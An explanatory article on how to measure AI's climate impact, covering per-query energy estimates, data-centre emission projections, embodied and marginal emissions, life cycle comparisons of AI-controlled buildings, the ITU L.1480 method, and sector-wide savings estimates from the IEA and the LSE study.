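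The measured energy use of the same model can vary with how it is tested. Providers usually process many requests at once, which uses the chips more efficiently. Some benchmarks process them one at a time, so their figures for energy per request are far higher. Elsworth and colleagues show that estimates from two benchmarks with different methods differed sixfold for the same version of Meta's Llama model.

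Estimates of energy use per query also depend on when they were made. In 2023 the researcher Alex de Vries estimated about 3 Wh per ChatGPT prompt. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated 0.3 Wh, assuming a newer model and newer chips. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave 0.34 Wh that year but did not explain what it included. Google reported that energy use for its median prompt fell by a factor of 33 in the year to May 2025. Any per-query figure is therefore likely to be out of date within months, and the newest of these already predate the models people use now.

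The energy used by a simple text query seems a poor guide to AI's total energy use, because queries now cover very different jobs. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reported in 2026 that generating video, reasoning at length or carrying out multi-step tasks as an agent can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA calculates that if simple AI answers replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, under 1% of what data centres use today.

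### Totals and projections

According to the IEA, data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before. Consumption by data centres built mainly for AI rose by 50%. The agency expected total consumption to reach 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity, and consumption by AI-focused data centres to triple. It also expected data centres' emissions to double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2% of the electricity sector's emissions.

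The agency's November 2026 outlook is slightly higher. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports a projection of about 1,000 TWh for 2030 along with the 70% rise in emissions. If both figures start from 2025, data centres' emissions per kWh would fall by roughly a sixth by 2030, so the emissions projection depends on cleaner electricity as well as on demand.

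Because these totals mostly cover electricity, they omit the second term of the formula. In *The growth the AI industry wants is disastrous for climate change*, the computing researcher Wim Vanderbauwhede adds it by including the emissions from making servers and constructing data centres. Vanderbauwhede uses growth scenarios from the IEA and the consultancy McKinsey and assumes that servers last three years. Under the IEA scenarios, annual emissions rise from about 150 million tonnes in 2020 to between 350 million and 1,250 million in 2035. Emissions in the worst industry scenario would use up the entire global CO2 budget for 2040, with embodied emissions of the same order as operational ones.

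Vanderbauwhede is right to add embodied emissions, and his code is public, whereas he notes that the IEA has not published its equations. The IEA's scenarios cover all data centres, so the results overstate emissions from AI. The worst case also assumes that the industry's own growth hopes come true, so it is a useful warning about what companies say they want to build, but not a forecast. However, the model leaves out new power stations, networks and water supplies, which lowers its estimates.

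Another way to capture emissions from manufacturing is to trace spending between industries. *Between 2010 and 2021, global emissions from digital technologies were largely obscured* (Axenbeck, Kunkel and colleagues, 2026) linked emissions to input-output data, which record what each industry buys from every other. It found that hardware, IT services and communications together accounted for 4.1% of global emissions in 2021. Between 77% and 87% of that arose upstream, in supply chains, and would fall under Scope 3 in a company's accounts. 42% of the emissions were counted under non-digital industries, such as carmaking, which buys chips and software.

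These results cover the whole digital sector, not AI specifically, and they end before the current AI boom. Axenbeck and colleagues define "embodied" to include all supply-chain emissions, even those from suppliers' electricity, so an assessor can't use their total as the embodied term in the formula. Their finding still matters for AI because it shows how much an assessment misses if it counts only the electricity the data centre consumes.

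Estimates of data-centre emissions vary widely even for past years. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) collects published estimates of global emissions around 2020, which range from 38 million to 330 million tonnes depending on the boundary and on whether they include embodied emissions. Projections also vary. The Irish Examiner's *Climate impact of AI vastly underestimated amid warning over data centres* reports that the British government now estimates its planned AI expansion could emit from 34 million to 123 million tonnes, or 0.9% to 3.4% of the country's projected emissions between 2025 and 2035.

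Demand is growing partly because AI is becoming cheaper. In a climate-modelling study at the MIT Sloan School of Management, John Sterman and Jennifer Turliuk estimate the warming from AI's own emissions at roughly 0.1°C by 2100.

### What makes first-order figures uncertain

Much of the uncertainty comes from secrecy. OpenAI has not published how much computing GPT-4's training took, so Falk and colleagues relied on unofficial reports of 54 to 60 million GPU hours. At 400 watts per GPU, their chosen value of 57 million hours comes to about 22,800 megawatt-hours (MWh) for the GPUs alone. Rottenberg and colleagues cite an estimate of 7,200 MWh for the same model. The two estimates differ by a factor of about three, and converting either to emissions also requires choosing a carbon intensity for the grid.

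Outsiders can sometimes measure what a company doesn't publish. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) used a NASA satellite to observe Colossus 2, a data centre that SpaceXAI powers with its own gas turbines. Nitrogen oxides are toxic combustion gases that damage air quality nearby and aren't counted in carbon totals. The permit for the permanent plant requires equipment that removes much of the gas, but construction ran late and the company kept using temporary turbines. In late July 2026 only 14 of 69 turbines had the equipment, and the satellite measured emissions far above what the permit implied.

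Such private power plants also undermine estimates that use a national average for electricity. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas generation to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) argues for data on each location and its power source, and uses signs in the infrastructure to distinguish AI data centres from others.

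AI is hard to separate from other computing. The same data centre may host email, film streaming and a chatbot, and a search engine may use AI for part of each answer. Rottenberg and colleagues, drawing on the IEA, name three obstacles: the boundary between AI tasks and others is blurring, operators publish little about what each kind of task uses, and studies define AI differently. Many researchers therefore use all data centres as a stand-in for AI, which overcounts because it includes other computing, though it also misses phones, laptops and networks.

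Data on chips are also thin. Mistral had to approximate the manufacturing impacts of its GPUs and says that nobody has compiled a reliable inventory of them. Nvidia puts the footprint of a system of eight H100 GPUs at 1,312 kg of CO2e before use, or about 164 kg per GPU including shared parts. Falk and colleagues estimated 128 kg for one A100, an older GPU. They caution against comparing the two figures closely, because the systems, databases and production technologies differ and Nvidia does not disclose enough for others to reproduce its result. Even with a dismantled card to examine, they had to use rough substitutes for data on the power-regulating components, because no database describes how manufacturers make them.

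### Average and marginal electricity

The right grid intensity for the formula depends on the type of assessment. An attributional assessment assigns a share of existing impacts to a product, so it uses the average emissions of the electricity on the grid. A consequential assessment estimates how a decision changes total impacts, so it uses the emissions of the marginal plants, which are the power plants that respond to the extra demand. Nuclear reactors and wind farms usually generate as much as they can regardless of demand, so a new data centre often means that gas or coal plants run harder.

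MIT Sloan's *Will AI derail global climate goals?* (2026) describes a case that Sterman and Turliuk use to show the difference. A technology company announced that its new AI data centre would run entirely on carbon-free power from an existing nuclear plant. The plant did not increase its output, so the homes and businesses that had used its electricity needed the same amount from elsewhere on the grid, where coal and gas generate nearly 60% of the electricity. Emissions rose, but the company's carbon accounts did not include the increase.

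In the worked example, 12,000 kWh caused 4.8 tonnes of emissions at the grid average of 0.4 kg per kWh. If the company signs a contract with an existing nuclear plant, its market-based figure may drop to almost zero. If a gas plant emitting 0.45 kg per kWh supplies the extra electricity, emissions actually rise by 5.4 tonnes.

Sterman and Turliuk's argument depends on the plant's output staying the same. If the contract prevents a reactor from closing, or pays for a wind farm that nobody would otherwise have built, the data centre's power may add little to emissions. An assessor therefore needs to estimate what would have happened to the plant without the contract. This is even harder over ten years, because steady demand from data centres may lead utilities to build new plants of either kind.

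Falk and colleagues chose the attributional approach because they wanted to describe the present impact of training and because non-specialists find it easier to follow. This approach suits a footprint for last year, but a government deciding whether to approve a data centre should also ask for the consequential figure.

### What companies have to disclose

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document their models' energy consumption, The Decoder reports, and regulators consider energy use when deciding whether a model poses a "systemic risk". The EU's AI Office and national authorities can request the documentation, but providers need not publish it, and the energy figure may be an estimate.

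Since 2024 the EU has also required operators of data centres with at least 500 kW of computing equipment to report their energy and water use each year to a European database. The public can see only aggregated results, which an assessor can use to check a national total but not to find the footprint of one site or model.

Company carbon reports fill some of the gap. The ITU and the World Benchmarking Alliance examined the public data of 200 digital companies for 2024. According to IT-Online, 89% reported Scope 1 emissions and 81% reported Scope 2, but only 47% reported on all the relevant parts of Scope 3, which includes the manufacture of the chips they buy. Yet Scope 3 made up 76% of total emissions among the companies that disclosed it.

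Companies that use AI have even less basis for measuring its emissions than companies that sell it. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026) points out that AI users have no widely accepted method for calculating these emissions, though auditors and regulators have begun to ask for the figures. It proposes a tiered method that lets a company start with whatever data it has, state its assumptions and replace estimates as providers disclose more.

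## Measuring second-order effects in a single use of AI

### Subtracting one assessment from another

To measure a second-order effect, Ligozat and colleagues write their comparison of an application with and without AI as a subtraction:

**Δ(M₂|M₁) = LCA(M₂) − LCA(M₁)**

M₁ is the application without AI, such as an ordinary office building, and M₂ is the same application with AI. Each life cycle assessment gives one figure per impact category, so the difference between them also has one figure per category. A negative figure means that AI has reduced that impact. For a smart building, CO2e might fall while mineral depletion rises.

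In an invented example, an office building emits 200 tonnes of CO2e a year under its old manual controls. AI control cuts this by 20 tonnes a year, but its equipment and computing add 3 tonnes, including a yearly share of the emissions from making the sensors and training the model. With AI, the building emits 200 − 20 + 3 = 183 tonnes a year, a net saving of 17 tonnes.

The 3 tonnes are a first-order effect, and the subtraction already accounts for them because M₂ includes all the AI equipment. The ITU calls a figure like the 17 tonnes a "net second order effect". It is useful to check whether a published saving is this net figure or one like the 20 tonnes, from which the first-order effect has not been deducted.

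Comparing whole applications also reveals harm unrelated to computing. Ligozat and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, whose roof-mounted laser sensors increase air resistance. An assessor who only subtracted the footprint of the chips from the fuel saved by smoother driving would miss this extra drag. Ligozat and colleagues therefore do not assume that an application is beneficial before counting its equipment.

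### Why not a single money value?

Ligozat and colleagues were responding partly to a formula that Bommasani and co-authors had proposed in 2021 for foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many tasks. The formula takes the benefit of using the model and subtracts the cost of its energy and all its other costs, such as chip production, waste and risks to biodiversity. Every term is in dollars, so the result is a single number.

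Converting every effect to dollars allows them to be added, but it requires deciding how much a tonne of CO2e is worth compared with a polluted river. Ligozat and colleagues consider those weights arbitrary. They cite a standard textbook on life cycle assessment, according to which science can't justify reducing the results to one score because the weights depend on ethical choices. They also criticize the 2021 proposal for giving no practical way to calculate its terms.

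A single total can also hide the most important comparison. Suppose an AI system helps rangers protect rare species. The system benefits biodiversity, but making its chips also harms biodiversity by polluting habitats. Someone judging the system would want to compare these two effects, but in a dollar total, the cost of the electricity for training could far exceed both.

The drawback of a list is that it doesn't tell the building's owner whether saving 17 tonnes of CO2e is worth some additional toxic waste. Somebody still has to weigh the two, but a list makes that judgement visible, and another reader can weigh them differently. Reporting carbon alone doesn't avoid the problem, because it gives every other impact a weight of zero.

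### Choosing the baseline

The 17-tonne saving depends on comparing the AI with old manual controls. Suppose the owner could instead have fitted a well-tuned ordinary thermostat, which saves 12 tonnes by itself. The baseline is then 188 tonnes. The building with AI still emits 183 tonnes, so the AI's saving falls to 5 tonnes, a drop of more than two thirds. If the ordinary thermostat saved more than 17 tonnes, choosing the AI instead would increase emissions.

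The right baseline depends on what would have happened otherwise. The figure of 200 tonnes is fair if the owner had no intention of changing the controls, but not if the old ones had worn out and had to be replaced anyway, because nobody would have installed another set of manual valves.

ETSI's *Guidelines for Assessing the Environmental Impact of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2026), from the European telecoms standards body, have the same technical content as the ITU's Recommendation L.1801. They require a "credible and up-to-date" reference situation. If assessors use the past as the reference situation, they must rely on observations of what the user did before adopting the AI system. They must also justify their choice of observations, in particular by showing that they did not cherry-pick them.

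These are good rules, but relying on past observations only prevents assessors from making up the history. Even if the manual controls performed exactly as recorded, they may be the wrong comparison if every similar building now has a programmable thermostat. An assessor can usually report both comparisons, giving a saving of 17 tonnes relative to the manual controls and 5 tonnes relative to a programmable thermostat.

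A small saving can also fall within the margin of uncertainty. Analysts often leave uncertainty out of estimates of avoided impacts, although it determines whether they can draw any conclusion. ETSI's *Simplified Method for including Uncertainty and Sensitivity Aspects in Calculations* (2025) addresses this with a way to estimate the probability that a digital product avoids any impact at all. Suppose the gross cut in the office building is between 14 and 26 tonnes. The net saving against manual controls is then between 11 and 23 tonnes, so the AI helps across the whole range. Against the ordinary thermostat, the result runs from a saving of 11 tonnes to an increase of 1 tonne.

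### Drawing the boundary

The system with AI and the system it is compared with have to deliver the same service. If the AI saves fuel by keeping the offices at 18°C when the old system kept them at 20°C, part of the saving comes from the lower temperature. ETSI's AI guidelines therefore require the same functional unit for both systems, equivalent treatment of performance, data quality and allocation, and a report of any remaining differences.

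The guidelines let the assessor leave out whatever is the same with and without AI, such as the walls, the lifts and the manufacture of the boiler. This saves a lot of work, but it makes the percentage saving larger. A saving of 17 tonnes is 8.5% of 200 tonnes, and a much larger share of what remains once the assessor removes the unchanged parts. The saving in tonnes is safer to quote because it stays the same either way.

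The boundary must, however, include everything that does change. A controller that reduces gas use may run the pumps and fans for longer, so their electricity belongs inside the boundary. When a trial covers only part of a building, the neighbouring rooms belong inside it too, because heat passes through internal walls. Three well-controlled offices can look efficient while the corridor and the floor below supply some of their warmth. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026) warns against accepting the results of such heating, ventilation and air conditioning trials without further checks.

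If many owners install the system, the assessment boundary has to widen again. Ligozat and colleagues recommend the attributional approach for a single application and the consequential approach for large-scale deployment. Extra demand for lithium or cobalt might lead companies to open mines with lower-grade ore, and extra demand for electricity might keep fossil-fuel plants running. Multiplying one building's 17 tonnes by a million would leave out those changes.

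### Choosing the period

Much of an AI system's footprint comes at the start, when engineers train the model and install the equipment, while the savings may build up slowly. *Toward a Time-Aware Assessment Framework for the Carbon Cost of AI-Enabled Decarbonization* (Xu, Akinci and McComb, 2026) lists the avoided emissions and the AI system's own emissions year by year, then discounts later years at a chosen rate. At 3% a year, a tonne avoided in the tenth year counts as about 0.74 tonnes.

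The examples are deliberately simplified, not measured. In one, AI control of heating and cooling avoids 7.5 tonnes of emissions every year from the first. In another, AI that predicts equipment faults avoids nothing for four years and then 12.5 tonnes a year. Over ten years each avoids 75 tonnes, while the AI emits 10 tonnes in the heating case and 8 in the maintenance case. Without discounting, maintenance has the larger net saving, at 67 tonnes against 65. With a 3% discount rate, heating control has the larger net saving, at 54.7 tonnes against 52.6.

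The ranking reverses at a discount rate of only about 1.3%. Xu and colleagues rightly treat the rate as a governance choice, because measurement cannot determine how much more an early tonne is worth than a late one. Assessors who discount should also report the undiscounted totals.

The baseline can also change during the period, although long forecasts of savings often implicitly treat it as fixed. In the office building, saving 17 tonnes a year for ten years would total 170 tonnes. But if the owner would have fitted the ordinary thermostat at the start of the fourth year anyway, the AI saves 17 tonnes in each of the first three years and 5 in each of the other seven, for a total of 86 tonnes.

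### Counting the AI system's own footprint

The AI's own footprint may well be small in narrow control systems. Xu and colleagues consider a hypothetical university laboratory building that uses 15 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year as well as a lot of heat. They assume that AI saves 8% of the electricity and 5% of the heat, which avoids about 745 tonnes of CO2e a year. Running the model in the cloud uses 6,000 kWh and emits 2.4 tonnes, about 0.3% of the saving. Even with another 100 tonnes for training and installation, the system avoids more emissions than it causes within the first year.

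The computing's footprint would have to be hundreds of times larger to cancel savings on this scale, but the savings are assumed, for a very large building, and don't show that AI control works. An error in the baseline would matter far more than the computing. In the invented office, using an ordinary thermostat instead of manual controls as the baseline reduces the saving by 12 tonnes, four times the AI's entire footprint.

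In a small building, the devices can have a larger footprint than the computing. In a 2020 study that Ligozat and colleagues describe, Bracquené and co-authors assessed a home heating system that adjusts to when people are expected to be at home. They counted the whole life cycle of the smart thermostats and found that the devices would almost always save more energy than they needed. They didn't count the energy used to learn the occupancy pattern, though, so their assessment was incomplete too.

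Training emissions are harder to divide when one model serves many customers. ETSI's AI guidelines advise caution because the number of uses keeps growing, which changes each user's share. For example, if a supplier serves 100 buildings but divides its training emissions among the 1,000 it hopes to sign up, it will report a tenth of the current training emissions per building.

### How much of the saving belongs to AI?

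Owners rarely install AI alone. It comes with sensors, motorised valves and new software, and sometimes with a new boiler. To separate the contributions, the assessor needs intermediate comparisons, as in this extended version of the office example:

| Controls | Emissions from the building, t a year | Added equipment and computing, t a year | Total, t a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old manual controls | 200 | 0 | 200 |
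| Well-tuned ordinary thermostat | 188 | close to 0 | 188 |
| Thermostat, occupancy sensors and fixed rules | 183 | 1 | 184 |
| The same sensors with AI control | 180 | 3 | 183 |

Here, "fixed rules" means plain software, such as "turn off the radiator when the room has been empty for half an hour". Once the sensors and rules are in place, the AI saves another 3 tonnes and adds 2, a net saving of 1 tonne. The 17 tonnes are still correct for the whole package compared with manual controls, but they would be misleading in a brochure for the model, since a buyer who already has the sensors would get almost none of that saving.

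The saving credited to AI can depend on the order in which measures are counted. Suppose the owner also insulates the office and halves its emissions. If AI comes first, it cuts 20 tonnes from 200 and the insulation then cuts 90. If the insulation comes first, it cuts 100 tonnes, and the same 10% improvement from AI cuts only 10. The total is 110 tonnes either way, before counting any equipment. When the owner has already insulated, AI's share is 10 tonnes. When the two measures are planned together, only the total is firm.

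Published cases can combine the effect of AI with the effects of other changes. AIOTI's *GHG impact assessment of vertical/cross-domains use cases* (2025), from a European industry association, includes an electric ferry service in Norway. In its reference scenario, diesel generators charge the ferry when the grid fails. In the digital scenario, wind or solar power and batteries largely replace the diesel, and software forecasts outages and manages the charging. The batteries and clean power surely account for much of the difference. A third scenario, with the same batteries under simple control, would show what the forecasting adds. AIOTI describes the assessment as preliminary and only partly aligned with the ITU method.

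Similarly, Orange's teleworking study compared 2020 with 2022. The pandemic changed office habits between those years, so the collaboration software can't have caused the whole shift.

Several companies may also claim the same tonnes. If the sensor maker, the software firm and the landlord each report 17 tonnes avoided, the three reports add up to 51 tonnes for a building that avoided 17.

### What climate papers evaluate

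Ligozat and colleagues wanted to know how often researchers make this kind of comparison. They started from *Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning* (2019), a long survey by Rolnick and co-authors of ways in which machine learning might help. They picked several of its fields, mostly ones that the survey marks as "High Leverage", among them smart buildings. They then took the papers that the survey cites in those sections and gave each one of six grades:

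- a: no mention of an environmental gain
- b: a general mention of one
- c: a few words about the gain, with no figure or only an indirect estimate
- d: an estimate of the energy saved, leaving out the AI service
- e: an estimate of the energy saved that includes the energy used to run the AI service
- f: a full comparison of life cycle assessments

About half the papers contained no environmental evaluation, although the survey had cited them for their relevance to climate change. Many others measured only a distant proxy, such as the program's running time. A few estimated the environmental gain, mostly as energy saved. None counted the AI service's own impacts, so none reached grade e or f.

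The sample is drawn from the citations of one survey and covers work published by 2019, and many of the papers set out to improve a prediction method rather than to measure emissions. The literature behind this widely cited list of promising uses contained very few measured benefits, but that doesn't mean the applications fail. For a reader interested in carbon, the missing benefits look more serious than the missing footprints, which may be tiny for a small forecasting model.

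Later authors have repeated this complaint more often than they have redone the count. Xu and colleagues wrote in 2026 that applied studies often omit AI-side emissions or report them inconsistently, but they cite Ligozat and colleagues for this. In *Digitalisation impacts on energy transitions and climate targets*, Wilson, Krey and colleagues consider a newer collection, the IEA's Energy and AI Observatory, to be biased towards industry examples, with little acknowledgement that an application may also create demand. They add that national databases tend to be similarly one-sided.

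### Trials in real buildings

Most tests of AI control take place in simulations. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) reviews controllers that use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the best score. It cites a survey by Wang and Hong, who found that only 11% of such studies had tested a controller in a real building. Vázquez-Canteli and Nagy also found that only a small fraction had. According to Wang and Hong, training takes too much time and data, the controllers need to be more secure and robust, and a controller trained for one building often doesn't work well in another.

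Silvestri and co-authors tested an AI controller in a real building that is heated and cooled through its concrete structure. The concrete responds slowly, so a controller has to plan ahead. They trained the AI on a simplified model of the building, calibrated with measured data, then ran it in the building for a two-month cooling season. Compared with the best-performing rule-based controller, a demanding baseline, the AI improved indoor temperature control by 68% and used no more energy.

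The extra comfort benefits the people in the building, but it isn't evidence of a carbon saving. If energy use for cooling was the same, the AI's own equipment and computing would slightly increase total emissions. To measure the potential saving, a trial would have to keep comfort at its previous level and compare the energy used for cooling with and without the AI. Two months of cooling data are also not enough to estimate the effect over a full year.

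In the simulation before the trial, the AI matched the temperature control of an ideal planning controller, which calculates the best actions from a model of the building, but used 29% more energy. Real planning controllers fall short of this ideal, but the fair comparison for a learning system may still be another kind of advanced control, not just a thermostat.

In simulations, Brandi and co-authors tested a trained controller in four scenarios with different weather, occupancy and temperature requirements. It used 5–12% less heating energy and improved temperature control. The same controller saved different amounts under different conditions, which is a reason to distrust any supplier that quotes one percentage for all buildings.

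A better field trial would measure the baseline by switching between the AI and the ordinary controller every week or so through a whole heating season, so that both run in cold and mild weather. It would exclude the first day after each switch, because the walls still hold heat from the previous period. An owner with many similar buildings could instead choose at random which get the AI first and use the rest as the baseline.

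### The ITU standard, L.1480

Rottenberg and colleagues write that AI's net impact is unknown partly because there is no standard method for assessing direct and indirect effects. The ITU does have a standard for part of this task, Recommendation L.1480, which it published in December 2022 and revised in July 2025. ITU (2025) describes it as a method for assessing how the use of ICT changes greenhouse gas emissions in other sectors, for a single user, a city, a country or the world. The revision added a formula for the calculation and two worked cases, one on teleworking and one on wind turbines. Wilson and colleagues consider the ITU's work a step in the right direction, but say companies have yet to build it into their normal reporting.

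An assessment under L.1480 has six steps: set the goal, set the scope, collect data and calculate, interpret the results, report them, and have them critically reviewed. The core of the assessment is a comparison between the user's activity with the digital product and a reference scenario over the same period. *Recommendation L.1480 quantifies all usage-related CO2 impacts, including the rebound effect*, an Orange article by two people who helped draft L.1480, describes the reference scenario as the user's activity without the digital product, or with an earlier one. The assessor may make this comparison before, during or after the product's period of use.

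During scoping, the assessor draws a consequence tree, a diagram that starts from the use of the product and branches into everything that changes as a result. For the office building, the branches would include the sensors and servers, the gas the boiler no longer burns, fewer visits by the heating engineer, and warmer rooms if the occupants turn the heating up. The assessor then chooses which branches to quantify and must give reasons a reviewer can check. Unquantified branches stay in the diagram, so readers can see what was left out of the calculation.

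The standard's three tiers set different requirements for higher-order effects, such as rebound, and for data:

| | Higher-order effects | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | Must assess, with numbers if these are robust and otherwise in words | As specific as possible |
| Tier 2 | Must identify, without estimating their size | As specific as possible |
| Tier 3 | Should identify | Generic data for screening |

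Even a Tier 1 assessment may describe rebound effects without quantifying them. The drafters say a company may use only Tier 1 results in external communication, and only after third-party review. AIOTI's summary describes Tier 3 assessments as not rigorous. A buyer who sees "calculated according to L.1480" on a product page should ask which tier the assessment was and who reviewed it.

ETSI's AI guidelines build on L.1480 with some points specific to AI. The assessor must identify the user and should describe the use narrowly enough to observe what people do. "A chatbot" is too broad, for example, because it could advise customers or summarise documents. The assessor should specify whether the AI replaces an existing digital service or creates a new use. Higher-order effects need monitoring over time because AI and the organisations around it change quickly.

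L.1480 covers only greenhouse gases for now, and ETSI leaves other impacts to the practitioner or to later work. An assessor who follows it alone will produce a single figure, whereas Ligozat and colleagues want a list of impacts. The guidelines partly make up for this by advising assessors to include other consequences in the tree, such as effects on water, biodiversity, health and jobs, even if nobody can calculate them.

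The wind turbine case is the simplest example of the method. A sensor inside each bolt reports its tightness once a day, so the operator can stop the turbine for inspections less often. The sensor system is not an AI product, though AI could analyse the readings. The functional unit is the monitoring of one turbine in France for 25 years, and the reference scenario is the same turbine, installed in 2025 and maintained without the sensors. Other power plants have to supply the missing electricity while a turbine is stopped, so the saving depends partly on how clean the French grid becomes by 2050.

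The sensors had no customers at the time of the assessment, so the assessors had no users whose behaviour they could observe and chose Tier 3. They took their maintenance data from interviews with turbine operators. Such an estimate can help an engineer decide whether to run a pilot, but advertising the saving would first require a few years of data from the turbine with and without the sensors.

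## Adding up second-order effects across whole industries

Governments and investors usually want to know what AI could save in a whole industry, not in one office building. Most estimates start from single cases all the same. The analyst takes the saving per use, estimates what share of the industry will adopt the AI system, and multiplies both by the size of the industry:

**industry saving = saving per use × adoption × industry emissions**

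Suppose a country's offices emit 100 million tonnes of CO2e a year (the numbers are invented). If AI control cuts an office's emissions by 10%, and offices responsible for half of the emissions install it, the country saves 5 million tonnes a year. But if the typical cut is only 7%, the offices that install it account for only 30% of emissions, and total office emissions would have fallen to 80 million tonnes without AI, the saving is about 1.7 million tonnes. That is about a third of the first estimate, although none of the three factors fell by more than 40%.

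The errors probably run in the same direction, so they would not cancel out. Firms publicise the trials that worked, and the databases that Wilson and colleagues criticised lean towards industry examples. Any exaggeration in the saving per use carries through to the total. The owners with the most to gain also tend to install a system first, so the average saving should fall as adoption spreads. Estimating the third factor requires a forecast of the industry's emissions without AI, which raises the same baseline problems as for a single building.

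### Power, food and cars

The most cited estimate of the benefits comes from *Green and intelligent* (2025), by Stern, Romani and colleagues at the London School of Economics and the consultancy Systemiq. It covers power, meat and dairy, and light road vehicles, which together emitted about 27 billion tonnes of CO2e in 2023. The researchers estimated that AI could cut these emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035. That is more than the European Union emits, according to Scientific American's *AI Could Be Harnessed to Cut More Emissions Than It Creates*.

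Their method differs from the simple formula mainly in how it handles adoption. They assume that a new technology spreads along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the market fills up. Its position on the curve depends on how affordable, attractive and easy to obtain it is. They rated each condition on a five-step scale from dark red to dark green and weighted it for each sector. They then matched all 125 possible combinations of ratings to market shares, using the history of similar technologies.

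To find the effect of AI, they rated each technology in 2035 with and without AI's help and compared the resulting market shares. For example, if AI makes a meat substitute taste better, its attractiveness rating rises and so does its market share. They estimated efficiency gains, such as more electricity from the same wind turbine, separately.

| Sector | How AI helps | Change by 2035 | Saving, billion t CO2e a year |
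|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Better forecasts and grid management | Up to 20% more output from the same solar panels and wind turbines | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | Better taste and texture of alternative proteins; in the higher case, also equal prices | Market share of alternative proteins rises from 8–14% to 18–33%, or to 27–50% in the higher case | 0.9–1.6, or 1.7–3.0 in the higher case |
| Light road vehicles | More shared trips, cheaper batteries, better-placed chargers | Fewer kilometres driven; adoption of electric vehicles 25–28 percentage points higher | 0.5–0.6 |

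The lowest figures in the last column add up to 3.2 billion tonnes and the highest to 5.4 billion. Nearly all of the difference comes from food. The power sector contributes 1.8 billion tonnes to both totals, so the published range includes no uncertainty about power, even though it makes up more than half of the lower total.

That uncertainty seems considerable. AI can't increase the amount of sunlight, so the extra output has to come from fewer breakdowns, better positioning of turbines and panels, and less curtailment, where grid operators switch generators off because the grid can't take their electricity. For recovered losses alone to raise output by 20%, panels and turbines would have to be losing about a sixth of what they could produce. Some congested grids may lose that much, but that is a lot to assume worldwide.

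The food estimate depends on how people eat. In the higher case, alternative proteins take up to half of the market by 2035, and AI helps to make them as cheap as ordinary meat and dairy in every category. The method credits AI with the entire difference between the two market shares, although better protein recipes would not be enough without new factories and changes in shoppers' habits. A change in diet on this scale is also close to a third-order effect, so a separate estimate of third-order effects could count it twice.

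### The comparison with data centres

Stern and colleagues compare these savings with the emissions of data centres, which they estimate at 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes a year in 2035. They calculated the emissions by multiplying power use in three scenarios by the global average carbon intensity of electricity. Their smallest estimated saving is twice their largest emissions estimate, and they conclude that the case for using AI against climate change is strong.

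The paper's figure for data centres is not a flattering one. It covers all of AI's activities, not just the helpful ones, and the IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025), published after the paper was submitted, contains projections lower than the paper's highest. However, the paper's figure leaves out the manufacture of the equipment.

The savings are the weaker side of the comparison because they are a potential that nobody has observed, whereas companies are already building the data centres. With the smallest estimated saving and the largest estimated footprint, AI would have to deliver half of the potential cuts to break even.

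The researchers list several limits. They studied only three sectors, ignored knock-on benefits between sectors, and considered AI as it was when they wrote, though it has since improved a great deal. These choices could make their estimate too low. They also left out rebound and any use of AI that raises emissions, which makes it too high. Their reasoning about rebound is one-sided. They say the savings would probably be much larger if they counted helpful rebounds, such as saved energy powering carbon capture, but they would also need to count the harmful rebounds they acknowledge.

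Outsiders can't easily check the numbers. Microsoft and PwC estimated 1–2.5 billion tonnes by 2030, and Google and the Boston Consulting Group estimated 2.6–5.3 billion. Stern and colleagues criticise both estimates because AI suppliers carried them out and didn't disclose all of their methods. The new study has passed peer review and has a technical annex, but researchers have to ask Systemiq for the data.

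### The IEA's estimate for wide adoption

In its Widespread Adoption Case, the IEA explores what would happen by 2035 if industry, transport and buildings widely adopted existing AI applications. *AI for energy optimisation and innovation* explains that the agency uses this scenario because AI's effects are hard to quantify beyond individual case studies.

The result is a saving of 1.4 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2035, about 4% of the energy sector's emissions. AI is assumed to save 2–6% in energy-intensive industries such as cement. Makers of machinery and transport equipment can save more than 10%, while wood products and mining save less and adopt AI more slowly. Two thirds of the savings in transport are on the roads, and half of those come from better management of lorry fleets, with adoption of 50–70% depending on the country. In buildings, most of the savings come from heating, ventilation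 and air conditioning. Homes contribute less than offices and shops because few will have the necessary sensors.

Uncertainty grows quickly when estimates are combined. The IEA says that better routes and driving make vehicles 5–10% more efficient. With 50% adoption and a 5% saving, lorry emissions fall by 2.5%. With 70% adoption and a 10% saving, they fall by 7%, nearly three times as much. Uncertainty about how much freight there will be in 2035 widens this range further.

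The 1.4 billion tonnes are nearly five times the data centre emissions that the IEA projected for 2035 in its main case, and three times those in its fastest-growth case. The IEA's web page *AI and climate change* gives a ratio of four for the main case, which also fits the agency's 2026 projection of about 350 million tonnes. The IEA calculated that matching the data centres' emissions in the main case would require adoption by about a third of energy-intensive industry, a quarter of high-tech industry and 15% of other light industry.

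The International Energy Agency (IEA) warns that "there is currently no momentum" that would ensure wide adoption of AI applications, and that their effect in 2035 could be marginal. Its *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) reports that most successes so far have been individual case studies. Many buildings and vehicles lack the necessary connections. Smart meters make up 43% of the world's electricity meters and only 10–15% of its gas meters, and a little over a quarter of cars can exchange data. Rules can also discourage adoption. Many electricity companies earn an approved return on what they invest in equipment, so they have a reason to prefer a new power line to software that does the same job.

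The 2026 report puts the potential at 13.5 exajoules, about 3% of the world's final energy use. The agency considers its data-centre projections the most reliable of its AI estimates and includes them in the scenarios in its yearly *World Energy Outlook*. It leaves the savings out of those scenarios. It also declines to combine the savings and the data-centre projections into a net figure, because they differ so much in scope and certainty. Its 2025 report shows the savings with low and high rebound, but sets no upper limit on how much could be lost.

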